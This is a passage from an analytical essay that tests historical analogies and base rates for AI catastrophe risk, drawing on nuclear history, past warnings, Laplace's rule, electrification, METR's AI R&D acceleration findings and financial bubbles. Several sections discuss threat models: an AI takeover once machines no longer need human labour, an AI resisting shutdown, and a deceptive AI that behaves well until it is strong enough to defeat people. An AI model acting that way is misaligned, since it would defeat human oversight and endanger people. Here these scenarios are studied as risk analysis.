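The best reply is to add to the argument that a corporation can act only through people. If its managers ordered something monstrous, employees could refuse or tell the police, and a company with no living customers would have no income. An AI that could do all its own work would not face these limits. It could also run thousands of copies of itself, while a company can't copy its best employee. With this addition, though, the argument applies only to an AI that can manage without people, even in power stations and chip factories. An AI that can't would depend on people much as a corporation does.

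Human employees don't always restrain a corporation, as the history of the East India Company shows. This London trading company had its own army, which won the Battle of Plassey in 1757 and gave it control of Bengal. By the 1790s it had more revenue than any other power in India. Like the conquistadors, it relied heavily on local soldiers and money. The British government was later able to take over its territories because it was stronger than the company. People might have no stronger institution to turn to against a superintelligence.

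In 2022, Grace considered AI catastrophe a reasonable concern but didn't see how anyone could conclude that it was overwhelmingly likely. Her comparison supports that position because it points out a missing premise without showing that the premise is false.

### The physicists and the politicians

In Understanding AI, Lee gives examples of wartime scientists whose work increased the power of Roosevelt, Truman and Churchill rather than their own. They include Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard, who worked on the atomic bomb, and the codebreaker Alan Turing. Lee explains that their insights were useless without resources that only governments could mobilise, such as those needed to enrich uranium and intercept messages. Grace adds that the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, and that bringing in John von Neumann, a scientist famous for his intelligence, did not eliminate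 the need for that labour and time.

Most of these scientists wanted the same thing as their governments, so their obedience doesn't show what would have happened if they had disagreed. In July 1945, Szilard and dozens of colleagues tried to change policy by signing a petition against using the bomb on Japan without first giving it a chance to surrender on published terms, but it had no effect. Klaus Fuchs, another physicist on the project, had more influence because he worked in secret. He passed details of the bomb to the Soviet Union, which helped it build its own sooner and changed the balance of power, even though Fuchs never ruled anyone.

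Lee's examples also compare people with different talents. Fermi was a better physicist than Roosevelt, but there is no reason to think he was a better politician. A superintelligence would be better than Fermi at physics and better than Roosevelt at politics. Lee replies that wealth and fame can matter as much as intelligence in politics.

Grace rejects some people's objection that all humans are too similar in ability for such comparisons to tell us much. She estimates that the best and worst chess players are about 2,000 rating points apart, possibly more than the gap between an amateur and someone who moves at random. Yet people with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average, which is some evidence that large differences in ability can bring modest rewards. But no human is far better than everyone else at science, persuasion and planning at once.

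### Whose help does the stronger side need?

The conquistadors' own abilities helped them, but they still needed other people's soldiers, just as companies need employees and the physicists needed governments. Those who provide this help have some power over the stronger side for as long as they can withdraw it. The Tlaxcalans could have abandoned Cortés before the Aztec capital fell, but afterwards they had no comparable rival to join.

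Humans never needed gorillas' help, so gorillas couldn't gain power over humans by withholding it. AI systems still need people to build their chips and supply their electricity, so humanity's position is not yet much like the gorillas'. It would become more like theirs if machines took over this work, even if AI became no more intelligent. We can't infer from these precedents how likely that is, or whether people would notice in time to keep some of the work for themselves.

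## Do nuclear weapons and past warnings of disaster give a base rate?

The case for catastrophe also requires that nobody stops a dangerous AI in time. To judge how likely that is, some people look at how societies dealt with earlier dangers that somebody foresaw. They often cite nuclear weapons, because physicists recognised the danger years before anyone built a bomb and governments have been trying to control it ever since. Others look at the whole history of warnings and ask how often they were justified. If either approach worked, it would supply a base rate, which none of the comparisons so far has done.

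### One nuclear age

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to give advice about AI. Hatz searched academic databases and the web, followed up reference lists, and sorted the works into four problem areas:

- **The early years of a powerful technology.** Several works study the failed Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international body would have run all dangerous nuclear work.
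- **Security and strategy.** One proposal adapts nuclear deterrence, so that countries would hold back from racing to superintelligence for fear that rivals would attack their AI infrastructure.
- **International institutions and agreements.** Many works discuss an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency.
- **Domestic safety rules.** Some would make AI developers prove that certain risks are below a set limit, as nuclear regulators do.

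These works also list many differences. A nuclear weapon is a physical object with a narrow purpose, while AI is software with uses throughout the economy. Private companies lead AI development, the technology changes quickly, and inspectors would struggle to monitor it. Nothing comparable to Hiroshima has convinced the world that AI is dangerous. Hatz thinks critics make too much of these differences, because a comparison can be useful without a close match. For example, inspections designed for uranium would probably fail on software, and recognizing this has led researchers to suggest monitoring computer chips instead.

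That is a good defence of the analogy as a source of policy ideas, but it doesn't help estimate the probability of catastrophe. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) describes how successfully the Soviet Union spied on the American and British bomb programmes. According to Hatz, Ord concludes that AI developers shouldn't leave safety work until just before they build powerful systems, since secrecy wouldn't hold rivals back for long. This is sensible advice whether the chance of a catastrophe is 1% or 50%. Hatz's review also left out works that made no recommendations, so it collects policy lessons by design.

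Hatz notes the objection that nuclear weapons are only one case. Ord calls the bomb "something of a natural experiment", because all five major powers of the Second World War tried to build one. Those were five attempts to build a bomb, but there has been only one nuclear age in which to see what people did with it. Ord recommends treating this history as another traveller's account of a nearby land, "not as a map".

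The nuclear case alone supports two different lessons. The United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of warheads after scientists had warned them about an arms race, but nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Leaders have feared retaliation, and a warhead does nothing until somebody fires it. An AI pursuing its own goals might not share that fear, and it could act without a person deciding that it should. The nuclear precedent is therefore most relevant to how governments behave when they compete over a dangerous technology, and provides almost no evidence about misalignment.

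### Rutherford's moonshine and Szilard's warnings

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said in a speech that anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech in a newspaper and soon thought of a way to do it. If a neutron could transform an atom so that it released two more neutrons, those could transform two more atoms, which would release four neutrons, and so on. Stuart Russell often tells this story to warn against trusting experts who say that superintelligence is impossible.

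Rutherford was right about the method he had in mind, firing charged particles at atoms. Nearly all the particles miss, so the process uses more energy than it releases. Szilard had a different idea, but he didn't know of an element that would make it work until after the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission, the splitting of uranium, in December 1938. Ord recounts that after the news came out, three other physicists independently thought of a chain reaction within about a week of one another.

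The Rutherford story shows that a leading expert can be wrong about what is possible. It can't show how often this happens, because people remember it for how soon he was proved wrong. Physicists have also correctly dismissed many perpetual motion machines, but people rarely tell stories about those cases.

Another physicist, Enrico Fermi, gave an estimate closer to the figures people now give for AI. In 1939 he called a chain reaction in uranium a "remote possibility". When his colleague Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote if we may die of it. The chain reaction turned out to be possible, which is consistent with a good estimate, since things with a ten per cent chance should happen one time in ten. We would need many such estimates to check Fermi's judgement.

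Szilard is the best example of someone who saw a new danger coming and tried to prevent it. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises a study in which Katja Grace examined how well he did. (MIRI is Yudkowsky's institute.) Szilard correctly predicted that a chain reaction could produce bombs thousands of times more powerful than existing ones, and that they could matter in a war with Germany. His attempts to do something about it were less successful:

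- He secretly patented the chain reaction in 1934, which neither kept the idea secret nor brought it to the army's attention.
- He persuaded physicists to withhold sensitive results, until Frédéric Joliot-Curie in France refused and published. Several countries then started nuclear programmes.
- He and Einstein alerted President Roosevelt in 1939. Roosevelt set up a committee, but it doesn't seem to have caused the later acceleration of the American programme.

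Ord adds that the committee's head filed away a crucial British report without showing it to his scientists. Real commitment came only after an Australian physicist flew over to find out why nobody had replied.

Szilard's warning could be counted as either right or wrong in a list of past warnings. He was right that an atomic bomb could be built, but he and his colleagues feared a German bomb, and the German programme fell far behind, mostly for reasons unrelated to anything he did.

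### Could the first bomb have ignited the atmosphere?

In 1942 the physicists working on the atomic bomb considered whether it might destroy the world by accident. According to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Edward Teller reportedly calculated that the heat of an explosion might start runaway fusion in the atmosphere. The energy from fusing nitrogen nuclei would make more nuclei fuse, until the whole atmosphere had burned. Teller took the problem to colleagues, including Hans Bethe, who later led the project's theoretical division.

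Whether this could happen depends on whether burning air would gain energy faster than it lost it. Three of the project's scientists, including Teller, set out a full calculation in 1946, the year after the first test:

1. They assumed that nitrogen nuclei would fuse as easily as they conceivably could, and that each fusion would release as much energy as possible.
2. They worked out how quickly the hot nuclei would pass energy to electrons, which would radiate it away. Air is transparent to this radiation, so the energy would escape.
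3. They compared the gain with the loss at each temperature. The loss was always greater. At the most dangerous temperature it was about 1.6 times the gain.
4. They estimated how much air a bomb would have to heat to that temperature, and found that no bomb then under consideration came close.

The three scientists still wanted further work, because their argument was complicated and they had few experiments to base it on.

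The probability in this story comes from an interview with Arthur Compton, who had led one of the project's laboratories. The novelist Pearl Buck published the interview in 1959, and Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the passage. Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about "three in one million", and calculation put it slightly lower. Horgan's *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

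Bethe rejected both the number and the idea of giving one. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible," he wrote in a reply quoted by Inside Science. He told Horgan that he had been completely certain before the test. His only worry was that the bomb's initiator, which he had helped design, might not work. The 1946 calculation supports Bethe in that it compares gains with losses and contains no figure like Compton's.

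The Manhattan Project's physicists went ahead with a nuclear test after concluding that it couldn't ignite the atmosphere, so the episode is a better example of how to deal with a frightening possibility than of recklessness. In AI debates, people sometimes tell the story as if the physicists had gambled with the world. For example, Alex Zhao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a comment on a petition called *Pacing the Frontier* that the Manhattan Project thought it might ignite the atmosphere but went ahead with a test anyway.

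Nuclear physicists sometimes miscalculated. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo in the Marshall Islands. Its designers expected an explosion of five to six megatons, but it reached 15, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo* (2014). *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains that the designers had ignored the reactions of one form of lithium in the fuel, and these reactions supplied most of the energy. Radioactive powder fell on inhabited islands, where people mistook it for snow and some ate it. An estimated 665 islanders received too much radiation, and a fisherman on a Japanese boat about 80 miles away died.

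The Castle Bravo bomb was at least two and a half times as powerful as its designers had predicted, based on the prediction Brookings reports. An error that large in the fusion rate would have more than erased the narrowest safety margin in the 1946 calculation of whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. But the 1946 calculation had protections that the Castle Bravo prediction lacked. The scientists exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure, and the amount of air a bomb would need to heat gave them a separate reason for confidence.

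Ord and colleagues draw a general lesson from such mistakes. A calculation only gives the probability of a disaster if the calculation is sound, so we also have to allow for the possibility that it isn't:

chance of disaster = (chance if the argument is sound × chance that it is sound) + (chance if it is flawed × chance that it is flawed)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance that the disaster happens if it does, the total chance of disaster is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's estimate.

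The same reasoning lowers very high estimates. Suppose Yudkowsky and Soares' argument, if sound, makes disaster 99% likely once somebody builds a superintelligence. A reader who thinks the argument has a 70% chance of being sound, and that the risk is 10% if it isn't, should put the overall risk at about 72%. These inputs are invented, but anyone nearly certain of catastrophe also has to be nearly certain that the argument is sound.

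The physicists who studied whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere knew which reactions to fear and could put a limit on each quantity. AI researchers can't yet do a similar calculation, because they have no equation that predicts a system's goals from its training method, and no known limit on how strange those goals could be. This is equally a reason to distrust confident estimates of "one in a million" and "99%".

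### Counting right and wrong warnings

Both sides can find many examples in the record of past warnings. Those who worry about AI can cite leaded petrol. Public health experts warned about it in the 1920s, but its manufacturers insisted for decades that it was safe. It damaged the brains of generations of children, and the last country to sell it for cars, Algeria, stopped only in 2021.

In February 1986 a Soviet magazine quoted Ukraine's energy minister as saying that the odds of a meltdown were one in 10,000 years. A reactor at Chernobyl exploded that April. In 1983, engineers at another plant had found that lowering the control rods into a reactor of this design could briefly increase its power, even though the rods were meant to shut it down. The minister's estimate was only as reliable as the assumption that the design had no such flaw.

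The early reassurances about Covid belong on the same list. Alexander recalls in Astral Codex Ten that some commentators said worrying about a pandemic might distract people from present problems such as anti-Chinese racism. Ball makes a similar complaint about AI warnings. The complaint proved wrong in 2020, which doesn't make it wrong now, but does show that a danger dismissed as a distraction can be real.

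Sceptics can point to warnings of disaster that proved wrong. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* by predicting that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Better crops and farming methods helped food production grow faster than population, and famine on that scale never came. Around 1999 Yudkowsky, then about twenty, expected advanced nanotechnology to arrive by 2010 and thought it would probably wipe out humanity. He has since disowned much of what he wrote at that age. His mistake is some reason to discount his confidence today, but not to discount other people's independent arguments.

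The millennium bug, or Y2K, is harder to classify. Many old programs stored years as two digits, so they would confuse 2000 with 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Sceptics point out that countries which did much less, such as Italy, had few problems either. Defenders reply that those countries depended less on old computers and benefited from repairs made elsewhere. Some missed faults did cause harm. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them the wrong result in a test for Down's syndrome. The bug was real, but nobody knows how bad it would have been without the repairs. When people act on a warning and no disaster follows, it is hard to tell whether they prevented one or the warning was a false alarm.

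People who cite ignored warnings also tend to start with a disaster and look back for someone who predicted it, and after most disasters it is possible to find someone. Examples chosen this way don't tell us what share of warnings are followed by disaster. To estimate that, we would have to start with a list of warnings, including the forgotten ones, and check what happened after each.

Alexander makes a rough attempt at this. He mentions falling sperm counts, dying insects, collapsing birth rates and several other warnings that most people neither refute nor act on. He thinks that without this habit of watchful waiting, we would have "changed everything dozens of times" for disasters that never happened. That may well be true, but nobody has listed these dozens of disasters, and several of his examples are unresolved. He concludes that there is no simple rule for deciding which warnings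 to take seriously.

Even a complete list of past warnings would mix disasters of very different severity. Leaded petrol, for example, did enormous harm without threatening human survival. Hardly any of the warnings that came true were about anything as bad as an AI catastrophe, and none could have been about human extinction, because no one would have survived to compile the list.

### Laplace's rule

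Suppose somebody tries to calculate a base rate anyway. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule that gives an answer even for something that has never happened. If there have been n cases, and the event occurred in s of them, then:

chance that it occurs in the next case = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule assumes that before we look at any cases, every possible rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. In effect, it adds two imaginary cases to the record, one in which the event occurred and one in which it didn't. With no real cases, it gives a probability of one half.

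Here are the results for four reference classes to which AI might belong. The first two totals are round numbers chosen for illustration.

| Reference class | Cases (n) | Outcome counted | Times it happened (s) | Chance next time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventions of all kinds | 10,000 | human extinction | 0 | 0.01% |
| Major technologies | 20 | human extinction | 0 | 4.5% |
| Weapons that could end civilisation, counting only nuclear ones | 1 | end of civilisation | 0 | 33% |
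| Arrivals of a much cleverer species | 1 | it displaces the others | 1 | 67% |

The highest figure is more than 6,000 times the lowest, although each follows correctly from the same formula. Changing the formula makes far less difference. Another common version, which adds half an imaginary case of each kind where Laplace adds a whole one, gives 2.4% instead of 4.5% for major technologies and 75% instead of 67% for a cleverer species.

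The two largest figures come mainly from the imaginary cases. A single real case is weak evidence, so the rule leaves the estimate fairly close to one half. If we found a second cleverer species, and it had displaced no others, the 67% would fall to 50%.

The 4.5% has a different weakness. The rule would assign the same probability to anything that no major technology has yet done, including making everybody immortal or turning the oceans to jelly. The probabilities of 23 mutually exclusive outcomes of this kind would add up to more than 100%.

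Laplace knew that his rule was meant for people with no other information. He calculated that if the sun had risen every day for 5,000 years, the odds that it would rise tomorrow were 1,826,214 to 1. He then said that anyone who understood why the sun rises should be far more confident. Forecasters call reasoning from a reference class the outside view, and reasoning from the details of a case the inside view. The inside view is better in Laplace's example because astronomers understand the solar system, but with AI, people disagree about both the details and the reference class.

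### Which class does AI belong to?

Philosophers call this difficulty the reference class problem. In the nineteenth century the logician John Venn gave the example of John Smith, an Englishman of fifty with tuberculosis. An insurer who wants to know whether Smith will live to 61 could look up the death rate for Englishmen of fifty or for people with tuberculosis. Smith belongs to both groups, but their death rates are very different.

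In 2007 the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that every major account of probability has some version of this problem, not only those that define probability as a frequency. He suggested treating all probabilities as conditional. The chance that someone lives to 61 given that he is an Englishman of fifty is different from the chance given that he has tuberculosis, and the two don't conflict. On this view, the mistake is to ask for Smith's chance without saying what it is conditional on.

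This removes the contradiction from the table, because a new invention can have a 0.01% chance of ending humanity while the arrival of a cleverer species has a 67% chance of displacing the others. But even with Hájek's remedy, somebody deciding what to do about AI still has to choose which condition to rely on.

The choice of class is easy to miss. Eden (2016) concludes in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policymakers, that the risk of AI is "essentially like the risk of any powerful technology", which puts AI in the class with no extinctions. Elsewhere Eden quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who says that "a tiny increment in problem-solving ability and group coordination" let humans leave the other apes behind, a comparison that puts AI in the class with one displacement.

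One standard rule, from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, is to use the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. An insurer assessing a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis should therefore use statistics on Englishmen of about that age with the disease, as long as there are enough of them. This rule works badly for AI because the classes with good statistics are very broad, and the narrow ones, such as people building machines cleverer than themselves, have at most one member.

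The remaining question is why each class had the record it did, which is again a question about mechanism. Past inventions did not exterminate us partly because they had no aims of their own, and people could stop using most of the ones that went wrong. The long record of survival is good evidence about a future AI that is also like this, but it covers machines of a different kind from an AI that pursues its own goals and resists being switched off. In the comparison with a cleverer species and its rivals, the cleverer species had hands, and the rivals could not shape its goals or read its mind. If we knew which of these facts would hold for a superintelligence, we would have little further need for a base rate.

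### Would anyone be here to count an extinction?

All the reassuring estimates above rely on the fact that humanity has never died out. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) list this among sceptics' arguments in *AI Risk Skepticism*, and reply that the past is a poor guide to AI. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander more harshly criticises people who say that nothing can ever happen for the first time but then panic about global warming. These replies are fair, but if AI's novelty is a reason to set aside two centuries of harmless machines, it is equally a reason to be wary of drawing conclusions from the apes.

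A more technical objection to relying on our survival is that if an earlier technology had killed everyone, nobody would be here to count it. Anyone looking back over history would therefore find no human extinctions, however dangerous the world was.

Ord and colleagues describe a real case in which scientists overlooked this. Before an American particle accelerator started up, physicists considered whether its collisions could destroy the Earth. They argued that cosmic rays had caused similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years and that the Earth and other bodies were still here. In 2005, when the accelerator had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's own survival was not sufficient evidence, since observers only exist on planets that have survived.

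Tegmark and Bostrom avoided the problem by using the date when the Earth formed. If disasters often destroyed planets, most observers would live early in the history of the universe, before a disaster reached them. The Earth formed fairly late, which suggests that such disasters are very rare. They put the risk from accelerators at less than one in a trillion per year.

Critics doubt that survivorship distorts the evidence as much as this suggests. The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues against the idea in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. A well-known thought experiment from the philosopher John Leslie shows why someone might reject the idea. A prisoner faces a firing squad, and every marksman misses. He could not have observed his own death, but his survival is still evidence that they missed on purpose, because he was more likely to survive if they meant to miss.

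Estimates of extinction risk can depend heavily on whether past survival counts as evidence. Suppose the world is equally likely to be safe, in which case no technology ever causes extinction, or risky, in which case each major technology has a 10% chance of causing it. Humanity then survives 20 major technologies. In a risky world, the chance of that is about 12% (0.9^20). Someone who treats survival as ordinary evidence will now put the chance that the world is risky at about 11%, and the chance that the next technology causes extinction at about 1%. Someone who does not count survival as evidence will keep these estimates at 50% and 5%.

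The critics have the better argument for recent history. People alive in 1945 could wonder whether they would survive the nuclear age, just as the prisoner could wonder about the marksmen, so having survived so far should reassure them somewhat. The argument is less clear for events that happened before anyone existed to wonder, because philosophers have not settled whether our existence is itself evidence.

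Survivorship bias also can't hide disasters that leave survivors. If technologies often came close to killing everyone, we would expect the record to include some that killed half of humanity, but it doesn't. The Second World War killed about 3% of the world's population. Ord and colleagues similarly recommend testing an estimate for a rare disaster against the smaller, more common disasters it also predicts.

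The check works for AI only if AI disasters come in all sizes. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote the safety researcher Rohin Shah, who expected people to learn from smaller AI failures before any that could cause extinction. In 2019 he put the chance that things would go well by default at about 90%. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that nobody knows how a future system might fail or how quickly AI will improve. If Shah is right, a count of serious AI accidents over the next few years will be better evidence about the risk than any base rate taken from bombs or famines. But a low count would not show that an AI was safe if it would behave well only until it was strong enough to defeat people.

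## What do past technology booms imply about the danger?

No technology has killed everyone, but that record gives no usable base rate for AI. Past technologies are better evidence on narrower questions, such as how quickly people adopt a new machine and how long accidents continue before people make it safe. People draw four conclusions from them. Some expect AI to spread slowly enough for society to adapt, and some expect a financial crash to show that claims about it were inflated. Others argue that economic growth has jumped before and could jump again, or that people will learn to make AI safe, as they did with steam boilers and aircraft. These conclusions concern how fast AI will change the world or whether people will correct its faults in time, but not what goals an AI would have.

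### Forty years to electrify the factory

Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David asked why American factories gained so little from electricity for so long. Around 1900, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the factories' mechanical power, and their share took roughly two more decades to reach half.

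A steam-powered factory had one big engine that turned overhead shafts, and belts carried the power from the shafts down to the machines. The first owners to switch to electricity replaced the engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts and belts, and they saved very little. The big gains came when each machine had its own small motor. Owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work and use cheaper single-storey buildings. But this meant building new factories and reorganising the work, and few owners would knock down a factory that still made money. Productivity didn't rise quickly until the 1920s, about forty years after Edison's power station opened.

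In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2025) expect something similar with AI. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity, not unimportant. They distinguish four stages: inventing an AI method, building products that use it, people deciding to use those products, and organisations and laws changing as a result. Each stage has its own speed limits, and better AI removes only some of them. They mention a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis.

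Their case for expecting time to adapt runs like this:

1. AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when developers build it.
2. Organisations are slow to trust a new system with anything important.
3. A system that misunderstood its instructions would fail at minor jobs before anyone gave it a major one.
4. People will therefore have many chances to notice such faults and correct them.

Kapoor and Narayanan illustrate the third step with a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before it could threaten the planet. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues (2023) similarly argue in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that an AI could manage without people only if mines, shipping, power stations and chip factories all ran themselves, and that people could intervene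 at each major step towards that.

The argument also counts against Yudkowsky and Soares' claim that humanity gets only one attempt at aligning a superintelligence. Collier argues that there will be more than one attempt if progress is continuous, even if it is fast.

### Who has to wait for adoption?

The third step works well for an AI that is clumsy or takes orders too literally, but it fails for one that behaves well in minor jobs because it is waiting to misbehave in a major one. Kapoor and Narayanan call deception "a mere engineering problem", and note that developers already test for it, can look inside their models and can use other AI systems to help. These are real advantages, but developers' tests sometimes miss serious faults. For example, Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed behaviour as severe as its models showed in the security exercises of 2026.

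AI also differs from electricity in that it might help people work out how to use it. Factory owners had to work out how to use motors well on their own, which took decades. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, notes that brain power took over when machines replaced muscle power, and raises the question of what will be left for people when machines replace brain power too. An AI able to redesign a company's work would remove one of the delays that David described, but the changes would still require new buildings, new laws and the consent of the people who work there.

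People even disagree about how fast AI is spreading now. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, which enthusiasts often call the fastest adoption in history. One reader of a blog run by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, doubted that this was a fair measure, because ChatGPT may have been a well-marketed release of a technology that had been in development for years. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Kapoor and Narayanan reply that having access to a tool is different from using it. Nearly a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used one on a given day. They also note that ChatGPT took another year to go from 100 million users to 200 million. Growth later sped up, and ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users by September 2025. By late 2026, more than a billion people were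 using AI of some kind.

AI can have a billion users and still be diffusing slowly. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. We would need recent figures for hours and tasks to judge how much work AI is changing. We could learn little about catastrophe from either sort of figure, because a dangerous AI would not need a billion users.

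Kapoor and Narayanan have since made a similar distinction. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, asked whether AI is a normal technology. He accepted that its effects on jobs had been slow, but worried about its use in cyberattacks and biological weapons. They replied that their argument about jobs relies on slow diffusion but their argument about misuse doesn't, since an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. They would counter misuse by strengthening society's defences. Programs that find software flaws far faster than any person have been free to download for years, and they have helped defenders more than attackers. They admit that the early internet was rougher, with teenagers knocking major websites offline.

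A rogue AI would not have to wait for organisations to change, except where it needed their factories or their trust. The history of electrification, though good evidence about wages and productivity, is therefore much weaker evidence about takeover. Kapoor and Narayanan also leave military AI out of their analysis, which is a large omission because armies that fear falling behind a rival have a strong reason to adopt it quickly.

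### The fastest adopters

The companies that build AI also use it, and they face few of the delays that slowed factory owners. Their employees write software, and the companies need no new buildings or permits to let a model help. If AI speeds up AI research, the resulting models could speed it up further, a process called recursive self-improvement. In his reply to the essay, Scott Alexander treated this as the central disagreement. Kapoor and Narayanan answered that better designs can't overcome limits outside the AI, such as the need for real experiments and the slowness of institutions. At the time they thought the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. They added in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if someone achieves it.

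The best evidence on this point is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks working at Anthropic, where they studied internal data on performance, computing power and staffing and conducted about 15 interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement was 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

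Other ways of analysing the same benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not account for the change (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Outsiders can't check all of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Measurement is also getting harder in general, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

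METR's assessment counts against the view that AI improving itself without people was far off, though METR did not find that this had begun. By Kapoor and Narayanan's own account, such evidence makes it more likely that they are wrong. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear.

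Research can also speed up while diffusion stays slow. Offsetting Behaviour's *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026) quotes the trading firm Citadel Securities, which argues that a technology that can speed up its own progress will not necessarily speed up its adoption. In that case, a few companies would have the most capable systems while the rest of the economy adapted slowly. Slow diffusion would then protect people's jobs for a while, but it would do little to protect them from an accident inside one of those companies.

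### When investors lose their money

Sceptics often compare AI to earlier bubbles. In 1846 the British Parliament passed more than 260 Acts for new railways. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko estimates that railway companies spent nearly 7% of national income on construction in 1847. Shares had roughly doubled between 1843 and 1845, and by 1850 they had lost about two thirds of their peak value. Companies never built about a third of the lines Parliament authorised.

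The internet boom ended in much the same way. The Nasdaq, an index dominated by technology shares, fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002, and investors lost about $5 trillion on paper. Telecommunications companies had borrowed heavily to lay cable that hardly anyone needed yet, and several went bankrupt.

| Boom | Investment | Fall in share prices | What companies built | Use afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
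| British railways, 1840s | nearly 7% of national income in 1847 | about two thirds, 1845–1850 | about 6,200 miles of line | passenger journeys more than quadrupled between 1850 and 1870 |
| Internet, late 1990s | over $500 billion by telecommunications companies in five years | 78%, 2000–2002 | about 80 million miles of optical fibre, most of it unused at first | users rose from about 400 million in 2000 to about 2 billion in 2010 |

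In both cases many investors misjudged profits, but those who expected the technology to change daily life were right. A share price depends on how much money a company will make, how soon, and how much of it competitors will take. Two railways between the same towns may ruin each other's shareholders and still give passengers excellent service. The crash also left cheap infrastructure for later companies.

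People remember these examples, however, because the technologies succeeded. Shares in makers of 3D printers soared around 2013 and then collapsed, and few homes have a 3D printer today. A crash can happen whether a technology goes on to transform the world or turns out to be a minor convenience, so finding out which kind AI is requires looking at what it can do.

By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The count includes leases lasting up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI, so we can't compare it directly with one year of railway building. The commitments show that these companies expect enormous demand, as railway companies did.

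Revenue is a better sign that customers find AI useful. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing 8 times a year in the part of 2026 he covers. This is strong evidence of demand, but it doesn't show that the companies will earn back what they are spending. Railway revenue also kept growing while railway shares fell.

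A crash would affect the risk of catastrophe mainly by delaying it. The largest models are expensive to train, and companies that couldn't raise money would train fewer of them. This might give researchers more time to work on safety, but companies short of cash could also cut their safety teams, and anyone could buy the chips of a bankrupt company. A crash wouldn't be evidence about whether developers can control a superintelligence or whether one could overpower people, so someone can consistently believe that AI shares are far too expensive and that AI is extremely dangerous.

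### Has growth jumped before?

Economies usually grow at a fairly steady rate for long periods, so a forecast that AI will multiply the growth rate sounds absurd to many economists. The best reply is that the growth rate has changed enormously before. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), fitted a series of growth modes to estimates of world output over two million years. In the hunting mode, output doubled about every 224,000 years. In the farming mode it doubled every 909 years, and in the industrial mode every 6.3 years. Each new mode was therefore much faster than the one before:

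hunting to farming: 224,000 / 909 ≈ 246 times faster

farming to industry: 909 / 6.3 ≈ 144 times faster

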